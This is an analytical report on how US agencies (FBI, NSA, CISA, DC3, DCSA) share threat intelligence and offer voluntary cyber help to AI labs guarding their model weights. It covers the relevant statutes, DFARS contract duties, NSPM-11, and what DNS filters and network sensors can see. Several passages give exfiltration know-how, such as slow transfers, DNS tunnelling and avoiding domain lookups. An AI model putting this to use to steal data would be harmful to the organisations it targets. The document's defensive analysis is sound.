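# Government threat-intelligence sharing and voluntary cyber assistance to private firms, and what they can do for AI labs

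## The agencies, the help they offer and what AI labs need to protect

US government agencies offer private companies help against hackers and spies. They publish warnings, brief executives in private, scan company networks for weak points and send technicians after a break-in. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the security agencies to offer willing AI companies this sort of help, including help with vetting staff. Nearly all of this assistance is voluntary, meaning a company may refuse or end it without legal penalty.

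AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. A foreign intelligence service would like to obtain a lab's model weights, the file that contains a trained model. A US agency knows which internet addresses that service's hackers use, how they get in, and perhaps which of the lab's employees the service has approached. The lab wants this information, but it does not want to hand over the weights or give up the right to decide who uses them and for what. The question is whether it can get useful help on those terms.

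### What a thief would take

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained that the weights are such a good target because they contain the result of every costly step, from the data and computing power to the refinements in method. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, besides the weights, needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and computing power to run the copy. A skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The prices are from 2024, but running a copy is still far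 cheaper than training a model. The defender's one natural advantage is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, and copying that much data takes time and creates traffic that someone can notice.

A lab cannot get a stolen copy of its model back. While customers use a model through the lab's own service, the lab can close an account or tighten a safeguard overnight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers lose this power once weights are out, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that nobody can recall such models and that users can remove their safeguards. The same reasoning applies to theft, but a spy service also has every reason to keep quiet, so the lab may never learn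 that a second copy exists. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Rivals can also imitate a model without access to its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) noted that the White House accused China in April 2026 of doing this on an "industrial" scale. NSPM-11 also covers distillation. Defending against it mostly means policing customer accounts, which is a different and easier job than keeping a foreign intelligence service away from the weights.

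### How a state attacker differs from a criminal

A state attacker is an intelligence service or military, or hackers working for one. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by people, time and money, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. A strong criminal group has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. An ordinary operation by a leading state has about a hundred people, including spies and burglars as well as hackers, a year and up to $10 million. They also have legal cover at home and can intercept communications. The most capable countries can run more than a hundred of these operations a year. The top class consists of a handful of operations, each with around a thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything public.

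These thresholds are rough judgments that RAND made in consultation with experts, not measurements. RAND's interviewees agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do.

States differ from criminal gangs in more than budget. A gang that wants money can usually find an easier victim, but a state that wants a particular model has to target a lab that holds it. The state can also use people instead of attacking the network. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribing an employee, blackmailing one, and getting an agent hired. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lab that studies only published cases sees a skewed sample. This is the main reason to think an intelligence agency can offer a lab something it cannot buy from a security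 firm.

### The agencies and their other interests

Each agency that might help a lab also has work of its own, and the help is bound up with it.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer intrusions as crimes and hunts foreign spies inside the United States. In its cyber strategy, the FBI describes itself as the only member of the US intelligence community with broad powers over both criminal and national security threats at home. It leads the government's pursuit of the attacker after a significant incident, and it warns companies that they have been hacked, often before they know. It has 56 field offices, each with a cyber task force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Justice Department’s Role in Cyber Incident Response*. Agents who help a victim are also gathering evidence for prosecutions and sanctions, and leads for operations against the same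 attacker elsewhere. The FBI promises to collect only what relates to the crime and to pursue "the actor, not the victim".

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for intelligence and helps defend the government's most sensitive systems. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center handles unclassified work with companies and includes the Super Intelligence Security Center, which was called the AI Security Center until 2026. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI of any kind. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page gives the center's purpose as securing AI in national security systems and in the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the US military). That purpose doesn't obviously cover a lab with no military customers, but NSPM-11 widened the center's focus to AI companies in general.

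In return, the NSA gets information. Morgan Adamski, then director of the Collaboration Center, said in AFCEA's *On Point*, an interview for a military communications association, that companies hold data that improves the agency's understanding of a threat. Her example was the satellite company Viasat, which shared technical traces of an attack on its network on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The White House later publicly blamed Russia for the attack.

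The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber-defence agency. It has no police role and collects no foreign intelligence, which makes it the least worrying agency for a company with secrets to let in. CISA's *Cyber Services Fact Sheet* says that the agency offers free assessments to public and private organisations, but that availability is limited. It says CISA manages the queue so that no sector takes too large a share and so that the data it collects is representative of the whole country. CISA wants to use what it learns from each company to help all the others, and a lab may not want its weaknesses used this way, even anonymously.

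Two offices belong to the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. The Cyber Crime Center, or DC3, began in 1998 as a laboratory for digital evidence and now has more than 500 staff. It supports criminal and counterintelligence investigations and runs a voluntary programme in which defence suppliers exchange threat information with the department. The programme had 1,300 member companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*. Its director, Terry Kalka, said there that up to 95 per cent of its threat data is missing from commercial sources (his own figure). He also said the department wants to know if someone has stolen the plans for a weapon, because commanders may need to change what they buy or how they fight. The same office also receives the incident reports that the law requires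 from contractors, according to DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is the agency that knows most about vetting people, and it also inspects companies cleared for classified work. DCSA's *Our Mission* lists vetting, counterintelligence and support against insider threats among its tasks. According to DCSA's *America's Gatekeeper*, the agency handles more than two million background investigations a year and deals with over 10,000 cleared companies. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations.

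### From advisory to vetting

Some kinds of help give an agency more access to a company than others. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Kind of help | What happens | What the agency can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Published advisory | Officials tell everyone how an attacker works and how to block it | Nothing about the lab |
| Private briefing | Officials tell selected staff about a threat to their company | What the staff ask and volunteer |
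| Indicator feed | The agency sends technical traces of attacks for the lab's software to search for | Nothing, unless the lab reports a match |
| Outside scanning | The agency probes machines that face the internet | Weak points that any outsider could find |
| Security test | Testers attack the lab's systems with its consent | Weak points inside, and how far an intruder would get |
| Sensor | A device or service watches some of the lab's traffic | That traffic, for as long as the sensor runs |
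| Incident responders on site | Investigators examine machines after a break-in | Logs, disk copies and whatever else the lab opens to them |
| Personnel vetting | Officials check staff or applicants against government records | Names, personal histories and who has access to what |

The first three rows cover threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, how they work and which traces they leave. An indicator is a trace that software can search for, such as an internet address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a file. The FBI plans to automate its indicator sharing so that the delay between detecting a threat and telling a partner falls from days to hours, and then to minutes. It also briefs companies, and by 2020 it had given them more than a thousand briefings on economic espionage alone. The FBI's *Private Sector Engagement* page says only that the bureau "may" provide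 assistance, information sharing and presentations, so it is unclear what a company gets by signing up today.

Access to the services further down the table depends on the company. The NSA offers free help only to companies with a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. It scans their internet-facing systems, runs automated attacks against their internal networks and filters their domain lookups. DC3 can place sensors on a member company's network. The FBI can fly in its Cyber Action Team after a major attack.

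The ranking is debatable in places. A filter limited to domain names may reveal less in a year than a good tester finds in a week. Vetting shows an agency nothing of the network, but it is at the bottom of the table because it intrudes on people's lives and on the lab's choice of whom to employ.

### Visibility, custody, authority and leverage

People who worry about government help tend to say that it gives an agency "access" or "control". Those words can mean at least four different things, as the example of an imaginary lab, Larkfield, shows.

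*Visibility* is what an agency can observe of a company's network, staff or systems. Because Larkfield routes its domain lookups through an NSA filter, the agency can see which outside services Larkfield's computers contact, and could guess from this which cloud provider the company is about to move to. Routing lookups through the filter does not move Larkfield's model weights.

*Custody* is possession of a copy of the weights, or control of the machines that hold them. Larkfield installs its model in a government data centre for a classified project. Government staff hold the administrator passwords, so they could copy the weights whatever the contract says.

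*Authority* is the legal power to dictate what is done with the weights or who may use them. For example, if Congress passes a law that lets an official forbid Larkfield to serve foreign customers, Larkfield must obey that order even if no official has seen its network or touched the weights file.

*Leverage* is practical influence without a legal order. Larkfield earns a third of its income from defence contracts, and a government test team has a list of its unfixed weaknesses. When an official remarks that a planned release seems premature, Larkfield postpones it.

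An agency can have any one of these without the others, but one can also lead to another. Custody means control of machines, so giving a sensor or an emergency responder administrator rights on the wrong server turns visibility into custody, even if nobody intended it. Leverage is the hardest to identify because no document records it.

### Why some expect help to suffice and others expect control

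The optimistic view is that agencies can supply what labs lack. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, and concluded that labs face threats from states that no single company can handle. They propose classified threat intelligence, public money for security that no company could justify commercially, and vetting adapted to AI work. Their experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft first in importance and better information sharing second. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that the recommendations could widen its market.) None of these measures requires an agency to hold the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise expects companies to need "advice and support" from intelligence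 agencies at the very highest level of protection, which falls well short of the agencies taking over.

Defence suppliers are the natural precedent for AI labs, because they are private firms that have kept military secrets for decades with government help. But cleared defence contractors have to accept inspections as a condition of their business, so the arrangement is only partly voluntary.

One reason to expect government control is that a lab free to decline help will sometimes do so because the help is slow, expensive or annoying to researchers. The lab compares those drawbacks with its own losses from a theft, but the theft could harm everyone. If the model weights matter enough to national security, a government might not leave that choice to the company.

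The government also puts pressure on AI labs as a customer. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, or materially change without federal approval, an AI system the military depends on. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, arguing that clashes like the one between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026, over military use of Anthropic's models, do not arise when the government controls the weights. This argument has some force where dependable supply is concerned, but government control may also make theft more likely. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways weights can leak, and names US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending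 on security.

A government can also intervene without custody. In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) said that leaving such decisions to companies means trusting firms with huge commercial incentives, while leaving them to governments could mean secretive choices with little public approval.

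The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks what would lead a government to decide that a lab is too important to remain private, and warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government could gain control of a lab gradually, without seizing it at any single moment. The lab might accept vetting, then a sensor, then a defence contract that makes both compulsory, and never receive an order it could challenge in court. The obvious reply is that each step comes with written terms that the lab can read before it agrees.

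## What the law lets agencies do when a company accepts help

Most of those written terms come from four public texts: a 2015 statute on sharing threat information, the statute that sets out CISA's powers, the Defense Department's rules for its contractors, and section 4(c) of NSPM-11. A lab's lawyer would worry about whether any of them could lawfully give an agency the weights or control over a decision about them. Only the contractor rules could do this against the lab's wishes, and a lab can come under those rules by signing an ordinary contract.

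### What counts as threat information

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing law) to let companies tell the government and one another about attacks without fear of lawsuits. Its protections expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Information that companies share before the law expires stays protected.

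The law covers indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) section limits an indicator to information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as an attacker's probing of a network, a vulnerability, a way past a security control, the channel through which an attacker controls a hijacked machine, and the harm an attack caused, including what the attacker stole. Any other attribute of a threat also qualifies, unless another law forbids disclosing it. A defensive measure is a device, procedure, signature or technique that detects, prevents or limits an attack.

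Suppose someone steals the weights of Larkfield, the imaginary lab. Larkfield could report that a two-terabyte file left its network at 3 a.m. for a server abroad, and could add the file's fingerprint. It doesn't need to send the file to describe the theft, so the law wouldn't protect it if it sent the file. Tampering is a harder case, because if an intruder altered the weights to plant some hidden behaviour, the altered weights might arguably be necessary to describe the attack. Even then, Larkfield would decide whether to share them.

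The law's definitions fit some of a lab's problems badly. A "cybersecurity threat" excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer term of service or licence. A rival who opens accounts and distils a model may be doing just that, in which case the law would not protect a lab that shared the evidence. However, a business contract may not count as a consumer term, and a distiller who uses stolen accounts is doing more than breaking the terms. The definition of an indicator also mentions tricking an authorised user into helping an attacker "unwittingly". A bribed engineer helps knowingly, but the definition's catch-all probably covers that case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to widen the definitions.

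The law also doesn't cover defensive measures that destroy or break into another party's system without consent, so Larkfield can't rely on it to delete a stolen copy of its weights from the thief's server.

The U.S. Code's section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires a company to remove some personal information, by hand or with software, before sharing an indicator. This applies only to details that the company knows to be personal and that do not directly relate to the threat. Larkfield would have to delete the name of an employee whose laptop happens to appear in a log, but could leave in the name of the engineer who copied the file.

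### Where the information goes and what officials may do with it

A company sends its indicators to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, by email, web form or automated link. To use the automated link, called Automated Indicator Sharing, a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The machines then exchange indicators in real time. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of this traffic is government indicators going out to participants.

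The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a company for sharing indicators under the law. When a company shares them with the government, this protection applies only if it uses the route the law prescribes. Congress made exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already sent and for a regulated company talking to its regulator. Larkfield may still phone the FBI about a crime or write to the NSA directly, because the law doesn't restrict other lawful disclosures, but it can't count on the same protection.

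Labs can also share indicators with each other without breaking antitrust law, as long as they don't use this sharing to fix prices or exchange customer lists. A lab that receives a warning has no duty under this law to act on it.

The President may set up a second route through another agency, but not through the Defense Department or the NSA, evidently because Congress wanted a civilian agency to receive the indicators. But the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title requires Homeland Security to pass indicators from the real-time system automatically to all the "appropriate Federal entities", which are the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, plus the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials may delay or filter the indicators only if the heads of all seven agree, and the delay or filter must apply to all seven equally. So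 Larkfield cannot give an indicator to CISA and keep it from the Defense Department.

Officials may use what they receive only for purposes that Congress listed:

- protecting computer systems and the information on them
- identifying a threat, its source or a weak point
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to a serious threat to a child
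- preventing, investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

A lab would welcome most of these prosecutions, since anyone who steals its weights has probably committed two or three of the listed crimes. But the list does not exempt the company that shared the information, so an espionage investigation prompted by Larkfield's report could lead to its own staff.

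When a company shares threat indicators, agencies must withhold them from anyone who requests them under freedom-of-information law. Sharing an indicator does not waive trade-secret protection, and the company can label it as proprietary. A criminal trial may still force disclosure.

Congress also barred agencies from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them. If Larkfield reports a badly configured firewall, no agency can use the report to penalize its lawful conduct. But an agency that already has power over cybersecurity may use shared indicators when it writes new rules. Twenty such reports could therefore lead to a firewall rule for everyone, if some agency has the power to make one.

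The best-known safeguard is the "anti-tasking restriction" in the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section. Nothing in the law permits an agency to demand information from a company, to withhold threat indicators because the company shares none, or to make sharing them a condition of a federal contract. The law also does not make a company liable for choosing not to participate.

This promise is weaker than it looks because it only governs how one statute is read. An official can't cite the 2015 law as the basis for a demand, but may have another basis. Congress left in place existing duties to report, contracts between companies and agencies, and authorised police and intelligence work. It also listed indicators that a company provides under "a statutory or authorized contractual requirement" among the disclosures that the law does not limit, so a contract can require sharing that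 the 2015 law leaves voluntary.

Congress could also require companies to share threat information. In 2022 it passed a separate law that requires certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service lists mandatory sharing, for example by cloud providers and security firms, among the options for renewing the 2015 law.

### Consent to monitoring, and help on request

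The 2015 law also lets a private company monitor its own systems for security purposes, and another company's systems with that company's written consent. This permission covers only private companies, so an agency that wants to monitor Larkfield's network needs some other legal authority.

Even so, Larkfield should be careful about what it signs. "Monitor" in this law means to acquire, identify, scan or *possess* information that a system stores, processes or carries. If Larkfield gives a security firm written consent to monitor all its systems, the firm could hold a copy of the weights without breaking this law. The firm could not pass the weights to an agency as threat information, for the reasons given above, but having them on one more company's machines is itself a risk. A consent form that names the systems the firm must not touch would avoid this.

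CISA's own power to help a company comes from the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* section, which allows it to give technical assistance and send incident response teams "upon request". The teams can look for an intruder, help restore services and recommend repairs. To add private specialists to a team, CISA must tell the company and get its approval. CISA may also provide continuous monitoring, but Congress described it as a service for critical infrastructure companies with industrial control systems, such as the controls of a power station. It may not cover a lab's research network.

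This help is voluntary for both CISA and the lab. The agency's director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom to help, and the agency can end a sharing arrangement for any reason. A lab that wants to share indicators with CISA may sign a standard agreement or ask to negotiate its own.

The section gives CISA one compulsory power, a very narrow subpoena. When CISA finds a vulnerable device on the internet that seems to belong to critical infrastructure but can't identify the owner, it may order a company that knows, typically an internet provider, to hand over basic subscriber details. A subpoena can cover no more than 20 devices, and CISA must notify the owner within seven days of identifying them. CISA could not use this power to obtain a file from a lab's disks.

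CISA cannot take the weights or decide who uses them. But a lab in a hurry may word its request so broadly that responders get more access than they need, and the statute does not list machines they must leave alone. If Larkfield wants such a list, it has to put one in the agreement, preferably before a break-in.

### Defence suppliers: joining a programme and signing a contract

A single regulation, 32 CFR part 236, covers both the voluntary help the Defense Department offers its suppliers and the duties it imposes on them. The current text is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015). The duties also appear in a standard contract clause in the department's purchasing rules (the DFARS), 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024).

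Both depend on "covered defense information". This is unclassified but sensitive material, such as engineering drawings with a military use, that the department gives a contractor or that the contractor produces or stores for the contract.

| | Voluntary programme | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| How a company comes under it | It holds covered defence information and signs a framework agreement | It signs a contract or subcontract that contains the clause |
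| Incidents | The department encourages reports beyond the compulsory ones | The company must report within 72 hours of discovery |
| Disk images | No duty | The company must preserve them for at least 90 days |
| Access for investigators | No duty | The company must give what a forensic analysis needs, on request |
| Way out | Either side may leave at any time | None in the clause |

A company in the voluntary programme receives threat information and need not act on it. The department states that taking part should bring no unfair advantage in competitions for contracts. But unless the department agrees otherwise, a company may share the information internally only with US citizens who need to know, and may use it only on systems in the United States. A lab with many foreign researchers would have to keep this information from much of its staff, possibly including the people who run the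 system under attack. To receive classified information electronically, a company also needs a facility clearance, the government's approval to handle secrets on its premises.

In 2024 the Department of Defense (2024) opened the programme to every contractor whose unclassified systems handle covered defence information. Contractors that hold this information must also report incidents, so any company that can join the voluntary programme is subject to the compulsory rules, and leaving the programme does not release it from them. An AI lab with no defence work can't join.

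A company can easily become bound by the clause. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a page from a threat-sharing group for defence companies, the department requires the clause in all contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf products. Main contractors must pass it on to subcontractors who handle covered information. If the Army buys subscriptions to Larkfield's chatbot, the clause may not apply to Larkfield. If a large defence firm hires Larkfield to adapt the chatbot to the Army's technical manuals, it probably will, even though Larkfield has never dealt with the department directly. Grants and research agreements carry the same reporting duty when they involve covered information.

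The Defense Department's power comes from the contract. Under its DFARS procedures, the contracting officer is supposed to check that the contract contains the clause before assessing the damage from an incident. If the clause is missing, the assessment may count as a change to the contract.

### A disk image with weights on it

Suppose Larkfield takes that job. It stores the Army's manuals on eight servers, and its engineers put the model's weights on the same machines for convenience. On Monday at 9 a.m. they discover an intruder.

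Larkfield has until Thursday at 9 a.m. to report to the department. It must also work out which machines, accounts and data the intruder reached, and check any part of its network besides the eight servers that the intruder may have entered. If it isolates malicious software, it sends a sample to DC3.

Larkfield must then preserve images of all the systems it knows to be affected. A disk image is a complete copy of a disk, including any model weights stored on it. Investigators use it to look for traces that an ordinary copy of the files would miss. The clause makes no exception for trade secrets or for files unrelated to the attack. So far the government has none of this data, but Larkfield now has a second copy of its weights to guard.

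If the department asks for the images, Larkfield has to hand them over. The department then has custody of whatever they contain, including any model weights. This happens under an ordinary contract, without a new statute or any order that mentions weights, and possibly without anyone on either side having thought about them.

How much of the model the images contain depends on how Larkfield set up its machines. If Larkfield divided the weights evenly among the eight servers and the intruder reached three, the images contain three-eighths of a model, which won't run. If Larkfield encrypted the weights and kept the key on a machine the intruder never reached, the images contain only scrambled data. The department could ask for the key as "additional information", but only if it is necessary for a forensic analysis. An analyst tracing an intruder seldom needs to know the numbers inside a model,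 unless the intruder tampered with them. The clause does not settle who decides what is necessary, and a company that hopes for another contract may not want to argue with the department.

The department must protect Larkfield's trade secrets against unauthorised use and release. But it may share them with other organisations that are affected by the incident or can help with it, with police and counterintelligence investigators, with its own support contractors, and with others "for national security purposes". These terms do not appear to permit the department to run Larkfield's model for its own work, though "national security purposes" could be read broadly. The clause also sets no deadline for returning or deleting the images. Under the regulation, agency records remain open to freedom-of-information requests, with notice to the company, whereas the 2015 law has a flat exemption.

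The terms are even looser for information "created by or for" the department, which it may use and release for any lawful government purpose. If the Army paid Larkfield to train a special version of the model, that version's weights might well count as such information.

The clause gives the department no authority over Larkfield, including over when the company releases a model or who its customers are.

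Larkfield could have avoided most of the trouble by keeping the weights off any machine with defence data on it. The separation would have to be good enough to stop an intruder, because the duty to preserve images also covers affected systems elsewhere on the network. Before signing, Larkfield could also have asked for a term letting it remove weights from an image. Such a term might hold up, because the agreement prevails where it conflicts with the regulation, as long as the department had the power to accept the differing terms. Whether a contracting officer would accept it, and how often the department asks for images at all, depend on practice and can't be determined from the clause or the regulation.

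The clause also does not require Larkfield to report the theft of its best model to the department if the model was taken from a system with no defence data and the theft does not disrupt critical support that Larkfield provides to the military. The clause is meant to protect the department's information, so a lab's weights benefit only when they are on the same machines.

### What NSPM-11 adds

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 is the only one of these texts that deals with AI companies by name. In it, the White House told the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. That deadline fell on October 3, 2026. The partnerships may include:

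- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners"

The word "may" lets an agency leave out any of these and still comply. A presidential memorandum of this kind directs officials, and section 4(c) contains no order to companies and no penalty for declining help.

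Section 7 also preserves the authority agencies already have by law and makes the whole plan subject to available funding. It creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a lab that signs up and gets no help cannot sue for it.

Section 4(c)'s choice of agencies is a little surprising. It does not name the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, or the director of the FBI, although the memorandum is addressed to both. CISA has the clearest statutory power to help any company that asks. The agencies named in section 4(c) are mostly military and intelligence bodies, and the Defense Department's established programme is closed to companies without covered defence information. The memorandum has to operate within existing law, so it can't by itself open that programme to a lab without such information. Giving that lab "similar" support would need another legal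 basis or a change to the regulation.

It is also unclear how far the similarity with defence suppliers goes. Those suppliers get technical support, but they must also report incidents, preserve system images and give investigators access to their equipment. An agency could offer AI labs the support alone, or it could propose the same duties as terms of the partnership. Section 4(c) permits both approaches, and a lab could refuse either one.

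Of the six forms of help, red-team exercises and joint research are the most likely to bring officials near the weights. Testers can work without a copy of the weights, either by attacking a lab's defences with a dummy file in place of the real one or by questioning a model through the lab's own service. Research on protecting weights inside a government facility might require a copy. Section 4(c) does not distinguish between work that needs a copy and work that doesn't, so it would neither oblige Larkfield to provide one nor limit what an agency did with one that Larkfield chose to provide. The partnership agreement would have to set those limits. Section 3(d) of the memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, and a lab without cleared staff would have to negotiate its agreement without knowing whether the annex affects it.

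## What government sensors and incident responders can see inside a private network

Larkfield, the imaginary lab, needs to know what an agency's equipment would record before it can negotiate sensible limits on the agency's access. Suppose an intruder has reached the machines that hold Larkfield's weights and is copying one terabyte of them to a server abroad. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about two and a quarter hours. The intruder could instead spread the transfer over 30 days at about three megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one high-definition video call.

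The intruder encrypts the connection, as nearly all websites do. Someone watching the line can't read the data, but can still see which two internet addresses are exchanging it, when, and how much.

### The NSA's filter for domain lookups

To reach a website, a computer first asks a server called a resolver to turn the site's name into a numerical address, using the domain name system (DNS). A protective DNS service is a resolver with a list of malicious names. The NSA offers one to defence contractors. A contractor sends its lookups to this outside resolver, so no government equipment enters its building.

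CISA runs a separate service, Protective DNS, for civilian federal agencies. According to CISA's *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024), the service compares each DNS lookup with lists of known threats. When it finds a match, it blocks the answer or redirects the computer elsewhere, and alerts the agency concerned.

The NSA tested its own service in a six-month pilot with DC3 and several defence suppliers. The service examined over 4 billion lookups and blocked more than 13 million suspicious connections, according to Sixteenth Air Force's *NSA Cybersecurity Collaboration Center Releases First Speaker Series Video*. The NSA team also used the logs to find malware on company networks and employees' devices, so people at the agency read at least some of the records.

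The NSA would receive at most a short lookup of the destination's name, because the terabyte never passes through the resolver. If that name is on its list, the filter blocks the connection before any weights leave, which is the best result any of these services could achieve. But an intruder who uses a numerical address makes no lookup, and one who rents space from a large cloud company looks up a name that Larkfield's own engineers use every day. Nextgov's *NSA, CISA Promote Domain Name System Incorporating Threat Information* (2021) reported that the two agencies cautioned against treating protective DNS as a complete defence.

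The intruder could also hide the weights inside DNS lookups, a known technique. Each lookup can carry perhaps 150 bytes of hidden data, so a terabyte would take almost seven billion lookups. That is more than the NSA counted in its whole pilot, and someone would probably notice.

The NSA would see which outside services Larkfield uses in its ordinary work, but no emails, code or weights. If Larkfield passed all lookups through its own internal resolver first, the NSA would see that someone at Larkfield looked up a name, but not who. It would see more from laptops that contact its resolver directly from home.

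The NSA notes that protective DNS can store suspicious lookups, and advises customers to find out how a provider will use their data. Larkfield should ask the NSA the same question, since the NSA's public description of its own service gives no retention period. Larkfield can leave the service by changing a network setting, but this doesn't delete the logs the NSA already has.

The NSA's list of services for defence suppliers still uses the AI Security Center's old name, so it may be out of date, and a lab with defence work should confirm the offer before relying on it. A lab with no defence work can buy a similar DNS filter commercially. NSA's *Selecting Protective DNS* compares several, though presumably none of them has the NSA's intelligence on foreign hackers.

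### A commercial provider with classified indicators

Through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), CISA gives sensitive and classified indicators to accredited private companies, which use them to protect paying customers. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) lists three services: blocking lookups of malicious domains, filtering email, and checking records of network traffic. Any US organisation could join, including a lab with no military customers.

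The equipment's location depended on the provider. Viasat (2021), one of three providers at the time, explained that the other two rerouted a customer's traffic through their own classified facilities, while Viasat put a sensor on the customer's premises. Viasat compared the difference to watching a household's internet router. From outside, an analyst knows that something in the house is contacting a bad address, but only a sensor inside can tell whether it is the phone or the laptop. (Viasat was selling the second approach, but the technical point is right.)

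The provider reads the traffic and warns the customer. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* (2013), if the customer agrees, the provider may also give the government three facts about a match: the time, the indicator and the customer's sector. A report might read "2:14 a.m., indicator 5521, information technology". The report would not name Larkfield, but an official who knew that indicator 5521 belonged to hackers who only target AI labs could make a good guess at who the customer was.

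Whether ECS would catch the theft depends on the destination. Traffic records typically include the addresses, the time and the number of bytes, so the provider would have a record of the terabyte leaving. If the receiving server is among the classified indicators, Larkfield would get a warning it might not get from any commercial product. If the intruder rented a new server last week, there may be no indicator to match. DHS stated in 2013 that ECS did not search for anomalies, so under that design a huge transfer to an unknown address at 3 a.m. would not raise an alarm by itself. The service that checks traffic records came later, and CISA described it as passive, meaning it warns the customer but does not stop the transfer. Viasat also offered human analysts, who might notice an odd pattern even without a match.

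The provider could learn a lot about Larkfield's ordinary work, especially if it filters email, because it would scan incoming messages and attachments. CISA would learn very little, as it says it does not monitor private networks through ECS, "directly or by proxy".

In 2013 DHS had not yet decided how long to keep its own ECS records. Larkfield's contract with the provider would have to limit how long the provider keeps any data. Larkfield would leave ECS by ending that contract, to which the government is not a party.

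ECS would suit an AI lab well, because the lab would benefit from secret intelligence while the agency stayed out of its network, but the programme may no longer exist. CISA named three providers in 2021, and Viasat (2023) announced in March that it was the only one left. CISA has since moved its *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page to an archive of material that may be out of date, without giving an end date for the programme. Viasat's *Cybersecurity services and solutions for world-class defense* still lists the service, so an interested lab would have to ask Viasat whether it is still available.

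### CISA's sensors inside the network

CyberSentry lets CISA see far more. CISA installs its own hardware and software at a company's site, and its analysts search the company's internal traffic for threats, often using sensitive government information. CISA's *CyberSentry Factsheet* (2023) says applicants must provide "in-depth network traffic and other telemetry" (telemetry means automatic reports from their machines). The company pays nothing and has its own dashboard, according to CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage*.

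In CISA's published examples, the analysts found an infected laptop on one company's network, spotted unencrypted login details travelling across another, and elsewhere helped stop employees from doing things they weren't authorized to do. After hackers tampered with SolarWinds software, CISA worked out within a few hours which CyberSentry members were at risk, because it could search data from all of them.

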